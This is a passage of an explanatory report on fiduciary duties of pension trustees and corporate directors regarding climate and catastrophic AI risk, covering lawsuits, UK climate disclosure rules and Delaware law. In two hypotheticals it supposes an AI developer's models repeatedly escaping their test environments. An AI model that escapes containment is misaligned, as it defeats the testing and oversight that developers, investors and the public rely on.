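For AI, an argument based on foreseeable loss is more useful than one based on a broken promise, because few pension funds have promised anything about AI, and a fund worried about lawsuits has an incentive not to.

### The young Canadians

Four Canadians born after 1990 brought the largest of these cases in October 2025, against the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board. The board manages nearly C$864 billion for more than 22 million people, most of whom must contribute. The four can start drawing their pensions between 2058 and 2069, according to *Legal Challenge to Protect CPP from Climate Risk* by Shift, a campaign group that supports them but is not a party to the case.

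They say the board has breached its duties by underestimating climate risk while investing billions in oil, gas and coal. One argument relies on impartiality, the duty to be fair between groups of beneficiaries, in this case people retiring now and those retiring after 2050. Another relies on the board's statutory mandate to avoid "undue risk of loss", a phrase that appears in more than 40 Canadian laws but that courts have hardly interpreted. They want declarations about the board's duties and orders for more disclosure, not money.

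The applicants also dispute how the board estimates climate losses. Ecojustice's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Climate Risk Case* (2025) shows that the board's published estimates of portfolio losses from physical climate damage have ranged from 4% to 15% as its methods changed. Ecojustice, whose lawyers represent the four applicants, says this appears to be the first case to challenge a financial institution's reliance on an outside firm's "black box" model. Norway's sovereign wealth fund found that the same model gave "implausibly low" losses. If a judge held that trustees must question a commercial risk model before relying on it, trustees could no longer simply accept a consultant's reassuring report on AI risk.

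The board has asked the court to strike out the claim before trial. It argues that it owes contributors and beneficiaries no fiduciary duty, or no "direct" one, as Brezden (2026) words it in *CPP Investments Claims No Direct Fiduciary Duty*. This appears to conflict with the board's statement to a trade magazine that it manages the fund in their best interests. Both could be true in law if the statute that created the board requires it to serve contributors and beneficiaries but gives individual contributors no right to enforce that requirement. Cynthia Williams, a law professor at Indiana University, says in Shift's *Statement* (2026) that the board's argument appears to contradict decades of pensions law.

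An Ontario judge began hearing the motion on November 12, 2026, and the case was still undecided in mid-November. Canadian judges normally strike out a claim only if it plainly could not succeed even if the alleged facts were true, so the four have a fair chance of getting past this stage. If they lose, the case will end without a ruling on climate risk.

The lawsuit may already have had an effect. The board added a climate disclosure in August, which Shift's *CPPIB's climate disclosure shows a snapshot without a strategy* (2026) interprets as a response to the lawsuit. In November, lawyers for the environmental group Stand.earth warned six other Canadian funds that investing in liquefied natural gas projects could expose their administrators to legal action, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Environmental group sends legal warning to pensions over potential LNG investments* (2026).

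### When members say the fund did too much

Three New York City pension funds decided to sell their shares in companies that own fossil-fuel reserves. Wayne Wong and other members sued in 2023, arguing that the trustees had breached their fiduciary duties by giving up good investments for the sake of "green" ones.

A state appeal court unanimously rejected the case in March 2025. The members would receive the same monthly payment whatever the funds invested in, so they had suffered no injury and lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. The judges took this reasoning from *Thole*, the Supreme Court's decision on fixed pensions, although state courts need not follow federal rules on standing (*Wong v New York City Empls.' Retirement Sys*, New York Appellate Division, First Department, 2025). They also found the claim speculative, because nothing suggested that the funds would run short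 or that the city could not cover a shortfall. In October 2025, New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal. Brad Lander, the city's comptroller, called that a "clear and decisive victory" (NYC Comptroller, 2025), but the courts never decided whether selling the shares was prudent.

The appeal judges added that investment decisions belong to the funds' trustees, and that neither the courts nor the legislature may interfere with them. They cited *Sgaglione v. Levitt* (1975), in which New York's highest court struck down a law that forced the state comptroller to buy bonds to help rescue New York City. So New York may be an exception to the general rule that a state can instruct its own pension funds. A statute requiring the comptroller to sell AI shares could fail for the same reason, though one requiring a study of the risk would interfere much less with investment decisions.

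Spence, the American Airlines pilot, got further than Wong because his plan held individual accounts, whose value falls when the investments do badly. In February 2026 the judge refused to reconsider his ruling and awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million, although the members had won no damages. According to Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026), the airline can satisfy part of the injunction by making its managers certify each year that they pursue "provable financial performance" and having an outside consultant check the certificates.

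The judge in *Spence* condemned the airline's divided loyalty. Even so, a cautious trustee who compared the case with the claims against inactive funds might well decide that doing nothing is safer. The legal fees could also encourage similar lawsuits, even where members have lost nothing.

### What ended the cases

| Case | Complaint | Outcome | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lynn v. Peabody* (US, filed 2015) | Too little | Dismissed | Members named no better course of action |
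| *McVeigh v. REST* (Australia, 2018) | Too little | Settled 2020 | No ruling |
| *ClientEarth v. Enea* (Poland, 2018) | Too little | Resolution invalid, 2019 | Validity of one vote |
| *McGaughey v. USS* (England, 2021) | Too little | Dismissed 2023 | Wrong kind of claim, no loss to the company |
| *Dawson v. Murphy* (US, 2022) | Too little | Dismissed 2024 | A political decision, not one for judges |
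| *ClientEarth v. Shell* (England, 2023) | Too little | Permission refused 2023 | Deference to directors |
| *Kim Min v. Kim Tae-Hyun* (South Korea, 2024) | Too little | Dismissed 2025 | Discretion, no proven loss |
| Claim against the Canada Pension Plan's board (2025) | Too little | Pending | Whether it owes the duty |
| *Wong v. NYCERS* (US, 2023) | Too much | Dismissed 2025 | Standing |
| *Spence v. American Airlines* (US, 2023) | Too much | Breach of loyalty, no damages | Conflict of interest, no proven loss |

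Of the six claims that judges threw out, five failed on standing, proof of loss or deference to the decision-maker. In the sixth, *Lynn*, employees of the coal company Peabody complained that their retirement plan had kept Peabody's shares as the company headed for bankruptcy. They lost because they did not say what the plan's fiduciaries should have done instead.

These decisions give little guidance on whether ignoring climate risk is prudent, because the courts decided them on standing (who may sue) or deference (who should decide). A fund that won on either ground cannot claim that a court approved its handling of the risk.

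### If the nurse sued over AI

Suppose the nurse sues her plan's trustees for imprudence because they have never discussed catastrophic AI risk, even though a tenth of the plan's money is in AI-related companies.

If the plan promises her a fixed pension, her case probably fails immediately under *Thole*. Her one possible reply is that the Supreme Court left some room for members who can show that mismanagement greatly increased the risk of losing their pensions. Members would normally lose their pensions only if both the plan and the employer failed, but a severe AI disaster could ruin her plan, the hospital and the federal insurer that backs private pensions at the same time. She would still have to show that the trustees' mismanagement made this more likely, and her plan's AI shares have almost no effect on the chance of a disaster.

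A member with an individual account can sue once she has lost money. While AI shares are rising, ignoring the danger has made her richer, so she has no loss to sue over. If she has $10,000 of a $100,000 account in AI shares and they halve, she loses $5,000, but she can claim only the part caused by the breach. If she proves that careful trustees would have held 6% in AI shares and kept the other 4% in something that held its value, that part is $2,000. With 20,000 members in the same position, the claim would be worth $40 million, enough to interest a law firm.

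The trustees would reply that careful trustees might have kept the full 10%. If the shares fell because customers bought fewer chips, they would add that the AI risk they ignored did not cause the fall. Even after an AI disaster, they could cite *Dudenhoeffer* on relying on market prices and point out that other plans had ignored the risk too. The plaintiff could probably prove that the trustees never considered the risk, but it would be much harder to prove that considering it would have changed the portfolio, and I expect her claim to fail there.

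A written warning that the trustees received and ignored would help her most. Suppose the plan had 8% of its money in a venture fund whose largest holding was one AI developer. The plan's adviser had told the trustees in a letter that the developer's models had repeatedly escaped their test environment, that a public accident could wipe out the holding, and that they should cut it by half. The minutes show that the trustees never discussed the letter, and such an accident happened a year later.

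That letter would weaken most of the trustees' defenses. The shares were unlisted, so the trustees could not rely on a market price. The loss was foreseeable, which the Korean court suggested could turn a poor investment into a breach. The adviser had named a better course of action, which the Peabody employees never did, and she could use its advice to calculate the loss. Judges would have no reasonable decision to defer to, because the trustees had not made one.

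The letter would not give her standing if her pension paid a fixed amount. She also would probably not know about the letter before she sued, because American plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents only after the judge has let the case proceed. Federal law entitles her to the plan's governing documents and annual report, but courts have mostly held that this right does not cover minutes or advisers' letters.

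Members elsewhere who first asked for information have had mixed results. McVeigh's request led to the Rest settlement, and Greenpeace won limited disclosure about a Luxembourg pension fund's approach to climate change. In 2024, a South Korean court refused to order the release of the national fund's records on its coal policy because disclosure could disrupt the fund and unsettle markets, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *SFOC et al. v. Minister of Health and Welfare*.

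## How did climate risk become something pension funds must assess?

In 2005, lawyers were still arguing over whether pension trustees could consider risks like climate change at all. Members who sued their funds over climate risk mostly lost, and in Britain the duty to assess it came from legislation instead. Since October 2021, the trustees of Britain's largest funds have had to study climate risk, test their strategy against it and publish the results.

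### From "may" to "must"

In the early 2000s, many trustees and fund managers believed that their duty to seek returns left no room for environmental or social questions. UNEP FI, a United Nations finance body, asked the law firm Freshfields whether they were right. The resulting report, *A legal framework for the integration of environmental, social and governance issues* (2005), covered nine countries, including Britain and the United States. Freshfields concluded that using ESG factors to predict financial performance more reliably was "clearly permissible and is arguably required in all jurisdictions".

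At the time, the opinion drew attention for what it permitted. Lawyers Weekly's *Laws support ESG issues* (2005) reported as a key finding that the duty to maximize returns does not prevent fund managers from considering ESG issues. The opinion did not bind courts, and a pension fund member would have struggled to win a lawsuit by relying on its phrase "arguably required".

Since 2000, British trustees had had to state in their written investment policy how far, if at all, they considered social, environmental or ethical matters, and they could answer "not at all". Regulations that took effect on October 1, 2019 required the policy to cover "financially material considerations", which include climate change and other ESG matters only if the trustees consider them financially material. Trustees could still say that climate change would not affect their fund, but they now had to take a view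 on it.

The Pension Schemes Act 2021 then let ministers make detailed regulations on how funds govern the effects of climate change. In the UK Government's *Government response* (2021), the pensions minister reported broad support for the proposed regulations and almost unanimous agreement in the industry that climate risk needed effective action. Britain became the first G7 country to require pension trustees to consider, assess and report on the financial risks of climate change, according to Hymans Robertson's *TCFD Regulations consultation response*.

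The British regulations turned existing recommendations into law for pension funds. These came from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which was set up in 2015 by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators then chaired by Mark Carney. According to evidence given to a UK Parliament committee, the task force published 11 recommendations in 2017 that companies and investors of any kind could adopt.

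### What the regulations demand

*The Occupational Pension Schemes (Climate Change Governance and Reporting) Regulations 2021* first applied to funds with at least £5 billion in assets, and a year later to those with at least £1 billion. They also cover every authorized master trust, a fund that many unrelated employers share, whatever its size. They stop applying to other funds whose assets fall below £500 million.

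Trustees must:

- oversee the climate-related risks and opportunities relevant to the fund, and satisfy themselves that their managers and advisers, other than lawyers, are dealing with them adequately;
- identify the risks and opportunities they expect to affect the fund over the short, medium and long term, and assess the effect on its strategy;
- analyze how the fund would fare in at least two scenarios of rising temperatures, one of them with warming of 1.5°C to 2°C, and repeat the exercise at least every three years;
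- build climate risk into the fund's general risk management;
- calculate four measures each year, namely the greenhouse gas emissions attributable to the fund's assets, the emissions per pound invested, how well the assets fit the 1.5°C goal, and one other climate measure of the trustees' choice;
- set a target for one of those measures, check progress every year and decide whether to keep the target or replace it;
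- publish a report on a free website within seven months of the end of the fund's year.

Trustees must produce the scenarios and calculations only "as far as they are able". The regulations define this as taking reasonable and proportionate steps, given the cost to the fund and the time involved.

The Pensions Regulator, which enforces the regulations, can order trustees to correct a failure and can fine an individual up to £5,000 or a company up to £50,000. If trustees do not publish the report, it must impose a fine of at least £2,500. The maximum fine is 0.005% of a £1 billion fund's assets, so trustees probably comply more to avoid embarrassment than the fine.

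All of these duties concern process. The regulations come closest to demanding a result when they require processes that let trustees manage climate risks "effectively", but trustees still choose the investments. Suppose a £3 billion fund owns a lot of oil shares. Its trustees model two scenarios, find that the fund would lose heavily in one of them, and say so in their report. They set a target of raising the proportion of their companies with reliable emissions data from 60% to 80%, miss it, and replace it with an easier one. They have complied in full while keeping the oil shares.

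Parliament can go further. The Pension Schemes Act 2026 gives ministers a power over what some funds invest in, although it is narrower than originally planned. According to Mondaq's *Mandation and pension scheme investment*, the power applies only to shared schemes, such as master trusts, that employers use for automatic enrolment.

### Risks without numbers

The regulations list tasks but do not specify how much weight trustees should give to what they learn. The Financial Markets Law Committee (FMLC), an independent body that tries to reduce legal uncertainty in financial markets, took up that question with a group of lawyers and investors chaired by a High Court judge, Sir Robin Knowles. Its *Pension Fund Trustees and Fiduciary Duties* (2024) is a short paper for trustees to have with them in meetings.

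The committee holds that whether a factor is financial depends on the motive for considering it, not on the factor's nature. This is close to Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's view of American law. The committee also defines "financial" broadly, so trustees should look for financial effects on a single investment, on the whole portfolio and on the economies the fund depends on. They may reject a short-term gain because it would endanger the fund's later returns. They may also turn down an investment with a quantified return because of a financial risk they can only describe in words, an approach the committee calls "numbers and narrative".

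That last point matters most for AI, because trustees lack a figure for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. The committee found it "very difficult to accept" that trustees could responsibly ignore climate change because its causes and consequences are uncertain. In 2014 the Law Commission had thought that some economy-wide concerns could be too remote and insubstantial for trustees to consider. The committee answered that climate change needed a fresh look because its physical, legal and economic risks had become apparent.

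A British judge might not view AI risk the same way as climate risk. Insurers have paid for floods and courts have heard climate claims for years, while the worst AI disasters remain forecasts. The committee's paper also has no legal force and does not push trustees in any direction. It does not require them to refuse fossil-fuel investments, and it says that too much caution is as inconsistent with their responsibility as too little.

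### Guidance that creates no duties

The campaign group ShareAction backed an amendment to the bill that became the 2026 Act. It would have added system-level considerations and foreseeable effects on members' standard of living to trustees' investment duties. Mallowstreet's *Statutory guidance set to clarify fiduciary duty* reports that in December 2025 the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, declined to put this in an act and promised statutory guidance instead. A 13-member expert group began drafting the guidance in March 2026, according to IPE.

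On March 23, the House of Lords voted 225 to 202 to remove the clause that would have required ministers to issue the guidance. Trustees would have had to "have regard to" the guidance. According to Burges Salmon's *A Step Back?* (2026), this meant they would have to consider it and be able to show they had, but could depart from it for rational reasons. Opponents feared that a government able to define members' best interests would change the definition to suit its politics. Repeated reversals at the US Labor Department suggest the fear was reasonable.

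The government published a draft for consultation in November anyway. Conway reports in *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* that the draft encourages trustees to consider long-term and systemic factors even when these are uncertain or hard to quantify. It lists "technological developments" alongside climate change and biodiversity loss as factors that may be financially material. It also suggests that funds work together on risks that none can manage alone.

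Under the draft, trustees may consider how their investments could affect members' future living costs, if there is a credible financial connection. This could give trustees another reason to be cautious about AI. If an attack with AI tools cut off electricity for weeks and prices soared, a pension paid on time would still buy less. But trustees would also have to consider that AI could make goods and services cheaper, as many people expect.

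The draft does not make any of this mandatory. Bell told Peter Bedford, a Conservative MP, that it "does not create new legal duties, protections or liabilities", according to UK Parliament's *Pension Funds* (2026). Bedford then asked what legal advice the government had on whether trustees would be in breach if they declined to act on ESG factors that nobody can quantify. In the answer UK Parliament published on November 27, Bell repeated that the guidance leaves the law unchanged but did not say whether those trustees would be in breach.

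Some lawyers think trustees already have a duty to consider climate risk. Pension Policy International's *How fiduciary duty is shaping pension fund attitudes towards climate risk* describes a June 2025 legal opinion that the known economic effects of climate change and nature loss already oblige every investment fiduciary to consider sustainability. The article doubts that a clearer duty would change much, because it blames the economic system rather than the law.

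The government is looking for ways to lighten the 2021 regulations, which remain in force for now. When it announced a review in June 2025, it was also considering extending reporting to nature risks and climate adaptation, as Abdi (2025) reported in *Govt to review pension climate reporting and proposes new sustainability rules*. The review, published on December 7, 2026, emphasized making reporting more proportionate and less burdensome, according to Professional Pensions' *DWP publishes TCFD review, outlining opportunities to reduce burdens* (2026).

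### The European version

The European Union's 2016 directive on workplace pension funds, IORP II, rests on a prudent-person rule much like the American one. Funds must invest in the best long-term interests of members as a whole. Member states must allow funds to consider the long-term effect of their investments on ESG factors, but funds are required to include ESG risks in their risk management and to assess their own risks at least every three years. That assessment must cover "new or emerging risks", such as climate change, only if the fund considers ESG factors in its investment decisions.

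The EU requires less detail than Britain does, and a fund that ignores ESG factors is exempt from part of the duty. But the EU wording is open-ended, so a Dutch or Italian fund could add AI to its list of emerging risks without waiting for a new directive. The European Commission proposed a revision in November 2025, mainly to build larger funds that invest more in shares and private companies.

### What the rules changed

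The Pensions Regulator's *Review of climate-related disclosures* (2023) examined a selection of the first reports produced under the rules, and its *Review of climate-related disclosures year 2* gave trustees further feedback. More than 60% of the reports in the regulator's 2024 review had some form of net-zero goal for 2050 or earlier, according to Pension Policy International's *Pension funds should take climate risk more seriously, say experts*. The regulations do not require such a goal, but the figure may not mean that assessing climate risk led funds to set one, because many adopted theirs around the Glasgow climate summit of 2021 for reasons that had little to do with the rules.

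There is less evidence of action. In October 2023 the pension consultant LCP said that the rules had increased the focus on climate change but needed to do more to help trustees reduce the risk, as Stapleton reports in *DWP urged to adapt TCFD regs to ensure they lead to climate*. By September 2026 only half of master trusts, all of which must follow the regulations, showed a focus on aligning their investments with the climate transition, according to Professional Pensions' *DC master trust investment in climate solutions lags, XPS finds* (2026). Huw Davies of the campaign Make My Money Matter said in a Green Central Banking article, republished by Pension Policy International, that many providers with net-zero targets still had weak voting records at oil and gas companies. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that pension schemes are "passively almost buffeted" by the wider economy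 when they could help shape it.

The largest visible change came in 2025, when The People's Pension, a master trust, moved more than $25 billion from State Street to Amundi and Invesco over sustainability concerns. Trustees who must report on how their managers handle climate risk have more reason to change managers, but nobody has shown that the regulations caused this move.

Bobby Riddaway, a professional trustee, argues that funds spend significant money and time on disclosures, scenario modeling and compliance, and comparatively little on climate solutions (Riddaway 2026, *Why pension schemes need to stop reporting on climate and start funding*). The expense is small relative to a fund's assets. If a £1 billion fund spent £100,000 a year on its report, that would be 0.01% of its money. But the work also takes up time in trustees' few meetings, and a long report on one risk may leave less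 time for the others.

The best evidence that disclosure alone can change where investors put their money comes from France, which required institutional investors to report on climate from 2016. Banque de France economists Jean-Stéphane Mésonnier and Benoît Nguyen compared those investors with others the law did not cover, and found that the French investors cut their financing of fossil-fuel companies by about 40% relative to the rest. Britain's £1 billion threshold would allow a similar study, comparing funds just above it with funds just below.

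Even the French result concerns who owns the shares and bonds, not how much oil the companies pump. Similarly, if pension funds sold an AI developer's shares after writing a report, the sale would probably change who owns the shares, not what the developer does.

### Five things climate had first

By the time Britain wrote its regulations, climate policy had a scientific authority, a unit of measurement, shared scenarios, a disclosure framework and an international target. AI policy has partial versions of some of these.

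The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed climate research since 1988, and governments approve its summaries line by line. AI is beginning to get an equivalent. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produced the International AI Safety Report in 2025 and again in 2026, and the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Trustees can use such reports to learn which dangers researchers take seriously, but the experts do not agree on how likely those dangers are.

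Trustees can add up carbon emissions and divide them among investors because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. A fund that finances 0.5% of an airline with emissions of 20 million tonnes counts 100,000 tonnes as its own. A fund that finances 0.5% of an AI developer has no comparable figure to multiply. Legislators use computing power as a proxy for risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they can do and in how well their developers control them. Even a fund's financial exposure to AI is uncertain. For example, estimates of American public funds' Nvidia holdings conflict.

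Central banks and financial supervisors publish standard climate scenarios with paths for growth, prices and emissions, which consultants feed into their models. The British government's science office published five AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023, but they are narratives without figures a fund could use. Climate models are also uncertain. The risk firm Ortec Finance, quoted in an article republished by Pension Policy International, estimated that British funds' returns could fall by up to 30% by 2050, while the Canada Pension Plan's loss estimates have shifted with its methods. Trustees had to start assessing climate risk before the modelers agreed.

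The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) recommended what companies in every industry should report to investors about climate risk, and international reporting standards have since incorporated its recommendations. The closest rules for AI, such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, require developers to explain how they assess severe risks, which is useful to trustees whose funds own shares in those developers. But the rules don't require a bank or an electricity company to tell investors how an AI disaster would hurt it, and a diversified fund has most of its money in companies like those.

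The regulations' 1.5°C measure comes from the international target in the 2015 Paris Agreement. No treaty sets a limit on catastrophic AI risk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to define levels of risk they would treat as intolerable, but the promise was voluntary and each company chose its own levels.

| British climate duty | What it relies on | Could trustees do the same for AI in 2026? |
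|---|---|---|
| Oversee the risk and check advisers | Nothing special | Yes |
| Identify risks over different periods | Scientific reports | Yes, without agreed probabilities |
| Analyze scenarios | Standard scenarios | Only with scenarios they or their advisers devise |
| Calculate emissions | A common unit | No, beyond the money invested in AI companies |
| Measure fit with the 1.5°C goal | An international target | No |
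| Set a target | A reliable measure | Only for something like the quality of data |
| Publish a report | Company disclosures | Yes, with little information from outside the AI industry |

An AI version of the regulations would therefore have to leave out most of the measurement. It might be cheaper, since a fund would not need emissions data from thousands of companies. But funds could also satisfy it more easily with stock phrases such as "an area we continue to monitor", which readers could not use to compare funds the way they can use emissions figures. The British regulator has so far treated AI as a tool. Its October guidance gives trustees seven principles for using AI in running their schemes, according to Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance for schemes on how to use AI* (2026).

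The 2019 investment-policy rule does not depend on any of the five ingredients, and its wording already covers more than climate. British trustees must include catastrophic AI risk in their written policy if they conclude that it is financially material, but trustees who have never discussed the risk have not reached that conclusion.

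## May a company's directors put safety ahead of profit?

Britain's climate rules bind the trustees who own shares, but an AI company's directors decide when it releases a model, and they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Delaware law lets directors be very cautious if they believe caution serves the company's long-term value. Directors of a public benefit corporation may go further. Delaware law rarely requires any board to be cautious unless another law already does.

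### How much caution long-term value can justify

Delaware follows shareholder primacy, the principle that directors must run a company for the ultimate benefit of its shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Judge J. Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for company disputes, wrote that directors must try to maximize the company's value over the long term (Laster, 2024). They may look after workers, customers and the public when doing so serves that aim.

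Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors made a decision in good faith and on an informed basis, and uphold it if it has any rational business purpose. They do not check whether it maximized profit. A shareholder can defeat the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it or had not informed themselves. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair, a much harder test to meet.

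A case Laster discusses shows how much discretion directors have. Before selling a division for about $700 a share, a company used its right to buy out retired executives at $162.46 a share, leaving $60 million more for the other shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court found no breach of duty. Laster thinks the board could also have chosen not to buy out the retirees, if it believed that current employees would work harder for a company that treated people well. The business judgment rule would have protected either decision.

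Suppose an AI developer's board delays a model's release by three months so that outside testers can finish, and the delay costs 2% of the company's value. If the testing removes a 1-in-50 chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company, shareholders break even. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, but a court would not require the directors to. The directors could also decide that a reputation for care attracts business customers, or that an accident would lead to a ban. Laster himself writes that a company that becomes a "pariah" by harming the wider economy will not create lasting value for its shareholders.

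Directors put this protection at risk if they say openly that shareholders' returns don't matter, as the Delaware Court of Chancery made clear in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a classified-ads website that offered most of its services for free. eBay owned a minority stake and had started a competing site. The two men adopted a rights plan, a device that makes it very expensive to build up a large block of shares. They said they wanted to stop eBay from taking control after their deaths and running the site for profit.

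Chancellor William Chandler canceled the plan. He admired the founders' wish to serve their community, but they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money. He wrote that directors of such a company must at least promote its value for shareholders.

The ruling is less of a threat to a cautious AI board than that sentence suggests. Chandler reviewed the rights plan under a stricter test, which Delaware applies when a board defends itself against a change of control. He did not order craigslist to charge for its ads, and he noted that the founders could preserve its culture while they held a majority. He also said that under the business judgment rule, courts won't question a board's rational views about how charitable gifts or higher wages eventually help shareholders. That rule normally covers a decision to delay a model. But a board would be in the craigslist founders' position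 if it announced that it was delaying the model even though shareholders would be worse off.

A board has much less freedom once it decides to sell the company for cash. In *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must then get the best price for shareholders. Revlon's board had favored a bidder who promised to support the value of notes the company had issued, and the court found that the board had breached its duty of loyalty. If a careless buyer offered $60 billion in cash for an AI developer and a careful one offered $55 billion, the directors of an ordinary corporation would have to prefer the higher offer, provided both buyers could complete the purchase.

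### The case against Meta's board

Directors may consider the outside world for their company's sake, and they might also have to consider it for their shareholders' sake, since most shareholders own many other companies. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, made this argument against Meta's directors in October 2022. According to *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), he objected to practices revealed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, to large share buybacks and to the board's rejection of proposals that would have shown Meta's wider effects. One of Haugen's documents recorded that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

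McRitchie argued that directors owe duties to stockholders and that sensible stockholders diversify. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. Because a diversified investor's returns follow the whole economy, he concluded that Meta's directors had to avoid profits that cost the rest of the economy more than Meta gained. He added that the directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock themselves, so they should have to prove that their decisions were fair. If the court would not apply this rule to every company, he proposed trying it on the few whose operations affect the whole economy. Frontier AI developers would have been obvious candidates for that group.

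Laster dismissed the case in April 2024, holding that directors serve shareholders only as investors in the company those directors run. Most of Revlon's noteholders had probably been its shareholders too, but the Supreme Court had still forbidden the board to favor them as noteholders. In another case, a chief executive who owned 15% of his company lost his job and sued the majority shareholders, and the court held that they owed him no fiduciary duty as an employee. By the same logic, Meta's directors owed McRitchie nothing as an owner of other companies' shares.

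Laster also doubted that the proposed duty would do what McRitchie wanted. He cited Kahan and Rock's point that an investor who owns every company in an industry gains when those companies all produce less and charge more. A duty to such investors could therefore harm the public. It could also make an AI company less cautious, if its diversified investors expected faster AI to raise the value of their other holdings.

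Laster took the problem of companies profiting from harm to others seriously, but thought Delaware law was "the wrong tool for the job." Delaware has about one million people, and a company that dislikes its law can incorporate elsewhere, as Tesla did that June when it moved to Texas after another Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's pay package. Laster wanted governments to prohibit or tax the harm directly.

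A company can still adopt McRitchie's rule voluntarily. Laster drafted clauses that would either limit a company to business that does not harm the wider economy or require its directors to serve stockholders as diversified investors. An AI developer's founders could put such a clause in the charter before raising money, and later investors would buy shares on those terms.

In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Gordon agrees that courts can't force a board to serve diversified shareholders, but he still argues that boards may choose to, and he gives new examples. Companies stay focused on one business because diversified investors, who can spread risk themselves, dislike conglomerates, even though this focus leaves undiversified shareholders more exposed. Companies also adopt standard governance rules that big investors prefer,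 even when directors think different rules would suit their own company better.

Laster's opinion gives boards less room than Gordon's view, because it allows them to consider other interests only as a means of increasing the company's own value. A board can avoid the dispute by recording in its minutes that a delay protects the company from ruin, which is a valid reason under both views. If it instead records that the delay will cost the company money but protect shareholders' other investments, it would be relying on Gordon's view, which no Delaware court has clearly adopted.

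### When trustees and directors both do their duty

The single-company rule can put two fiduciaries in conflict. The pension fund in the earlier example gained from a delay that cost an AI company 10% of its value, as long as the delay cut the chance of an economy-wide disaster by at least about 0.7 percentage points. The company's directors would need a much larger reduction. Even if the disaster would wipe out the company, the delay is worthwhile for the company alone only if it cuts that chance by at least 10 points. If the delay cut it by three points, the trustees would be right to ask for the delay and the directors would have good reason to refuse.

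In *When Fiduciaries Collide*, Paul Rissman, co-founder of the advocacy group Rights CoLab, describes this conflict between trust law and corporate law. He expects frustrated trustees to campaign against directors' re-election more often than they try to replace the board. He doubts these campaigns will achieve much, because a director who loses such a vote may only have to offer a resignation, which the rest of the board can decline. He names AI as a fast-growing concern for pension fiduciaries.

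The business judgment rule usually gives the board a choice, although Rissman treats its duty as requiring it to refuse the trustees' request. Directors could accept if they believed that doing so would also benefit the company, and few judges would look closely at that belief. Their legal duty strictly conflicts with the request only if they are sure that the delay would harm their own company over the long run.

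### Safety laws and the duty of oversight

Directors must also monitor their company. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders of a healthcare company sued its directors after the company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery approved a small settlement but said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach this duty if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems it reports. Because this is a breach of the duty of loyalty, a company's charter cannot excuse them from paying damages, though it can for carelessness.

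Plaintiffs rarely win these claims, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. Its board had no food-safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report food-safety problems to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim go ahead because, although managers had to meet food-safety regulations, the board itself had no system for monitoring the company's most important risk. In 2021 the Court of Chancery also allowed a claim against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

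An AI developer's central risk is arguably the behavior of its models. A board that never discussed whether the models could escape their tests or help someone make a weapon would look a lot like Blue Bell's. But both Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety regulation, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to extend the duty to risks that no law addresses. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder claim that the directors of SolarWinds had neglected cybersecurity. Russian hackers had used the company's software to break into its customers' systems. The judge criticized the board, but the shareholders had not shown that it let the company break the law or otherwise acted in bad faith.

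Before 2026, a suit over frontier AI safety in the United States would have looked more like the one against SolarWinds. State legislators have since changed that without amending fiduciary law. SB 53 has applied in California since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company chooses much of what the framework says, but it breaks California law if it doesn't follow the framework it has published. The board therefore needs a system for learning whether the company is following its framework.

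New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The state will exempt the reports from public-records requests. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says the Illinois law starts in 2027.

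The fines are tiny for companies of this size. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Delaware still does not let directors break the law because paying the fine would be more profitable. Laster calls that reasoning "law as price" and says it would earn an F in a class on Delaware corporate law. A fiduciary who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal, however small the fine. Directors could then be personally liable to the company for whatever the violation cost it, including lawsuits and lost customers.

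Officers owe oversight duties comparable to directors', as a Delaware court confirmed in a 2023 case about McDonald's. A head of safety who kept alarming test results from the board could also face a claim.

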